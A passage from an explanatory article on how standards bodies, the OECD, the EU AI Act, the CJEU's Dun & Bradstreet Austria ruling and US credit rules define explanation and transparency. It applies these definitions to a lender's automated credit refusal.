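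ISO/IEC (2025) revised both definitions in the technical specification TS 6254. It defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". The earlier wording requires the system to express factors, which System A does not do if it outputs only "refused". Under the newer wording, System A can still be explainable, because someone who reads its formula can comprehend the reasons. This is close to Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability, which also allows people to understand a system either by inspecting it or through an explanation it produces. The specification notes that "some circles" call this concept interpretability and does not try to separate the terms.

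For transparency, the specification replaces "made available" with "communicated". A lender that put the trees on an obscure web page would have made them available, but probably would not have communicated them to the applicant.

The specification also distinguishes the two kinds of black box. A "closed box" is a system from which others can obtain only outputs, and an "opaque box" is one whose decision process is not intelligible from its structure or content. If System B's trees were published, it would no longer be a closed box, but it would still be an opaque one. ISO/IEC note that a structure with millions of parameters is not usually intelligible, even to someone with full access to it.

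The definition of an explanation matters most for our applicant. ISO/IEC define it as the result of expressing a "rationale" or a "justification" so that people can understand it. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision process. A justification contains enough information to choose the decision, "without assumption" about which causes affected the process. Biran and Cotton distinguish justification from explanation, whereas ISO/IEC treat justification as one of the two things an explanation can express.

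The letter about default rates would therefore count as an explanation if it gave enough reason to refuse the loan. The specification allows explanations for end users to favour comprehension and control "over faithfulness to the inner-workings of the system". In context, this is mainly sensible advice to select facts that users can understand and change, such as late payments. But a lender that relied on these definitions alone could send an applicant an explanation unrelated to why System B refused them. The specification's measure of behavioural accuracy, like Ayonrinde and Jaburi's behavioural faithfulness, compares only outcomes, so it would not reveal that the analyst's formula leaves out overdrafts.

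### Disclosure without explanation

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025), deals only with transparency. It lists kinds of information that an organization can disclose about a system's context, the system itself, its models and its datasets. These include intended and precluded uses, the type of algorithm, where the data came from and how much computing the model needs. The standard also defines "carbon footprint" and "water footprint". A lender could disclose much of this information without saying anything about how System B treated a particular applicant.

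Under the standard, some disclosures are inappropriate. For example, it may be wrong to release source code that contains proprietary code. ISO/IEC allow organizations to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosing each item, so an organization can follow the standard and still keep secret the part of its system that an applicant most wants to know about.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, combines disclosure and explanation in a single principle called "transparency and explainability". Its AI Principles, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, call on those who develop and operate AI to commit to "transparency and responsible disclosure". Developers and operators should help people understand what AI systems can and can't do, make them aware when they are interacting with one, and give them information that enables them to challenge outputs that harm them. Where "feasible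 and useful", this includes plain information about the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output. That part of the principle is close to Miller's view that explanations are adapted to the person who receives them. However, the principles are not legally binding, and a lender could argue that explaining System B was not feasible.

In recent American state laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models, transparency means the disclosure of company policies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks describing how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will require published safety frameworks from January 2027. A company can comply with these requirements without explaining any of its model's outputs. The laws do not cover a lender's 500 decision trees, so they do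 not help our applicant.

### The EU AI Act: different duties to lenders and applicants

The European Union's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. If the lender bought System B from a software company, the company would be the provider and the lender the deployer.

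Article 13 requires providers to make the operation of high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and the measures for human oversight. Where applicable, the instructions must also cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

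Suppose System B reports a risk of 0.3. To interpret this, a loan officer needs to know whether it means a 30% chance of default, over what period, and which facts it leaves out, such as an inheritance the applicant expects. This is interpretability in NIST's sense, because the officer relates the output to its purpose. It also depends on the reader, as in the account by Tomsett and colleagues. The Act's recitals are not binding rules, but they guide how courts read it, and one adds that deployers should be able to understand how a system works. That is closer to Lipton's account, but Article 13 does not require anyone to be able to work through 500 trees.

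Article 86 gives the applicant a right to information, which Article 13 does not. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the system played and of the main elements of the decision.

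The lender might explain that System B estimated the risk, that a loan officer reviewed the estimate, and that the refusal rested mainly on the overdraft. This answer is selective, as Miller expects everyday explanations to be, and it covers the loan officer's part in the decision as well as the model's. The article does not require the lender to describe System B's mechanism. But the lender's staff cannot tell from the trees which facts mattered, so it is less clear how much the lender must find out about System B before it can name the main elements of a decision.

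Both articles were originally due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the rules on classification were also postponed. As of December 2026, a lender could therefore argue that Article 86 does not yet apply to any system.

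### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: the procedure actually applied

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people in the EU a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, so an applicant does not have to wait for the AI Act. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), explained what this phrase requires in a dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract.

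In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract because she was not creditworthy enough according to an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. She asked how the agency had reached this result. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. CK applied to have that decision enforced, but the enforcement authority rejected her application, even though the agency had sent her nothing more.

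CK sued again, and a court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answers. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

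The CJEU began by comparing language versions of the regulation. Where the English version has "meaningful", other versions use terms for useful, relevant or important, while the English and German words can also suggest that information is intelligible. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that can mean "procedure" and "principles". The judges also considered the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. They concluded that CK could require the agency to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.

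The judges held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company still has to explain its process when that process is complex. CK had to be able to understand which of her personal data the agency had used, and the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how much different personal data would have changed the result. Such an account is a counterfactual explanation, which answers the contrastive question that Miller thinks people usually have in mind.

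The holding requires the company to describe the procedure it actually used, and to present that description in a form that suits the person who receives it. "Transparent" here describes the information itself, not whether the mechanism is understandable or whether information is merely available.

The words "actually applied" bring the judgment close to Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of faithfulness, though the judges do not use the term. If the agency's real assessment differed from the result it had reported to CK, it had to explain the difference. For System B, the judgment seems to lead to these results:

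| What the lender supplies | Discloses information about System B | Transparent in Lipton's sense | Sufficient under the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 trees | Yes | Only tree by tree | No, because it is not concise or intelligible |
| The 5,000 answers for this application | Yes | No | No, for the same reason |
| The analyst's formula | Only indirectly | No | No, because System B did not apply it |
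| The facts System B used and the effect of the overdraft | Yes | No | Probably |

System A's formula is much simpler than the ones the judges had in mind, but "3L + 2D − Y" would still mean nothing to an applicant who did not know what the letters stood for. The table of points, with a sentence about what one fewer late payment would have changed, would probably be enough.

The applicant may be unable to check whether the explanation is true. The judgment does not give people a general right to see the other customers' scores on the expert's list. If a company believes that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must submit the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. A lender therefore can't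 withhold information about its system simply by calling it secret, but in some cases only a regulator or judge will be able to compare the explanation with the model.

### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR right to an explanation concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender might try to avoid it by having a loan officer approve every refusal. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier ruling about the credit agency SCHUFA that limits a similar workaround. Under that ruling, a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. CK could therefore demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet even though the phone company had made the decision to refuse her.

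If the loan officer really weighs System B's estimate against other information, the GDPR right may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act would then matter more, because it covers decisions based on a system's output even when a person makes them. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

American credit law applies whether or not a machine made the decision. Under the rules that Broniatowski quotes, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender would have to mention the overdraft if it was a principal reason, but the quoted rule does not require the lender to say what change would have led to approval. The letter about late payments would break the rules because it gives the wrong reason, and so would the letter about default rates, because it describes other borrowers.

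The same rules are relevant to the branch manager's note, which the language model considered. The note was probably personal data, because it was an opinion about the applicant in the applicant's own file. A lender that mentioned the late payments but not the note would have trouble defending its explanation under either the European or the American rule, whether the omission made the explanation unfaithful or only incomplete.
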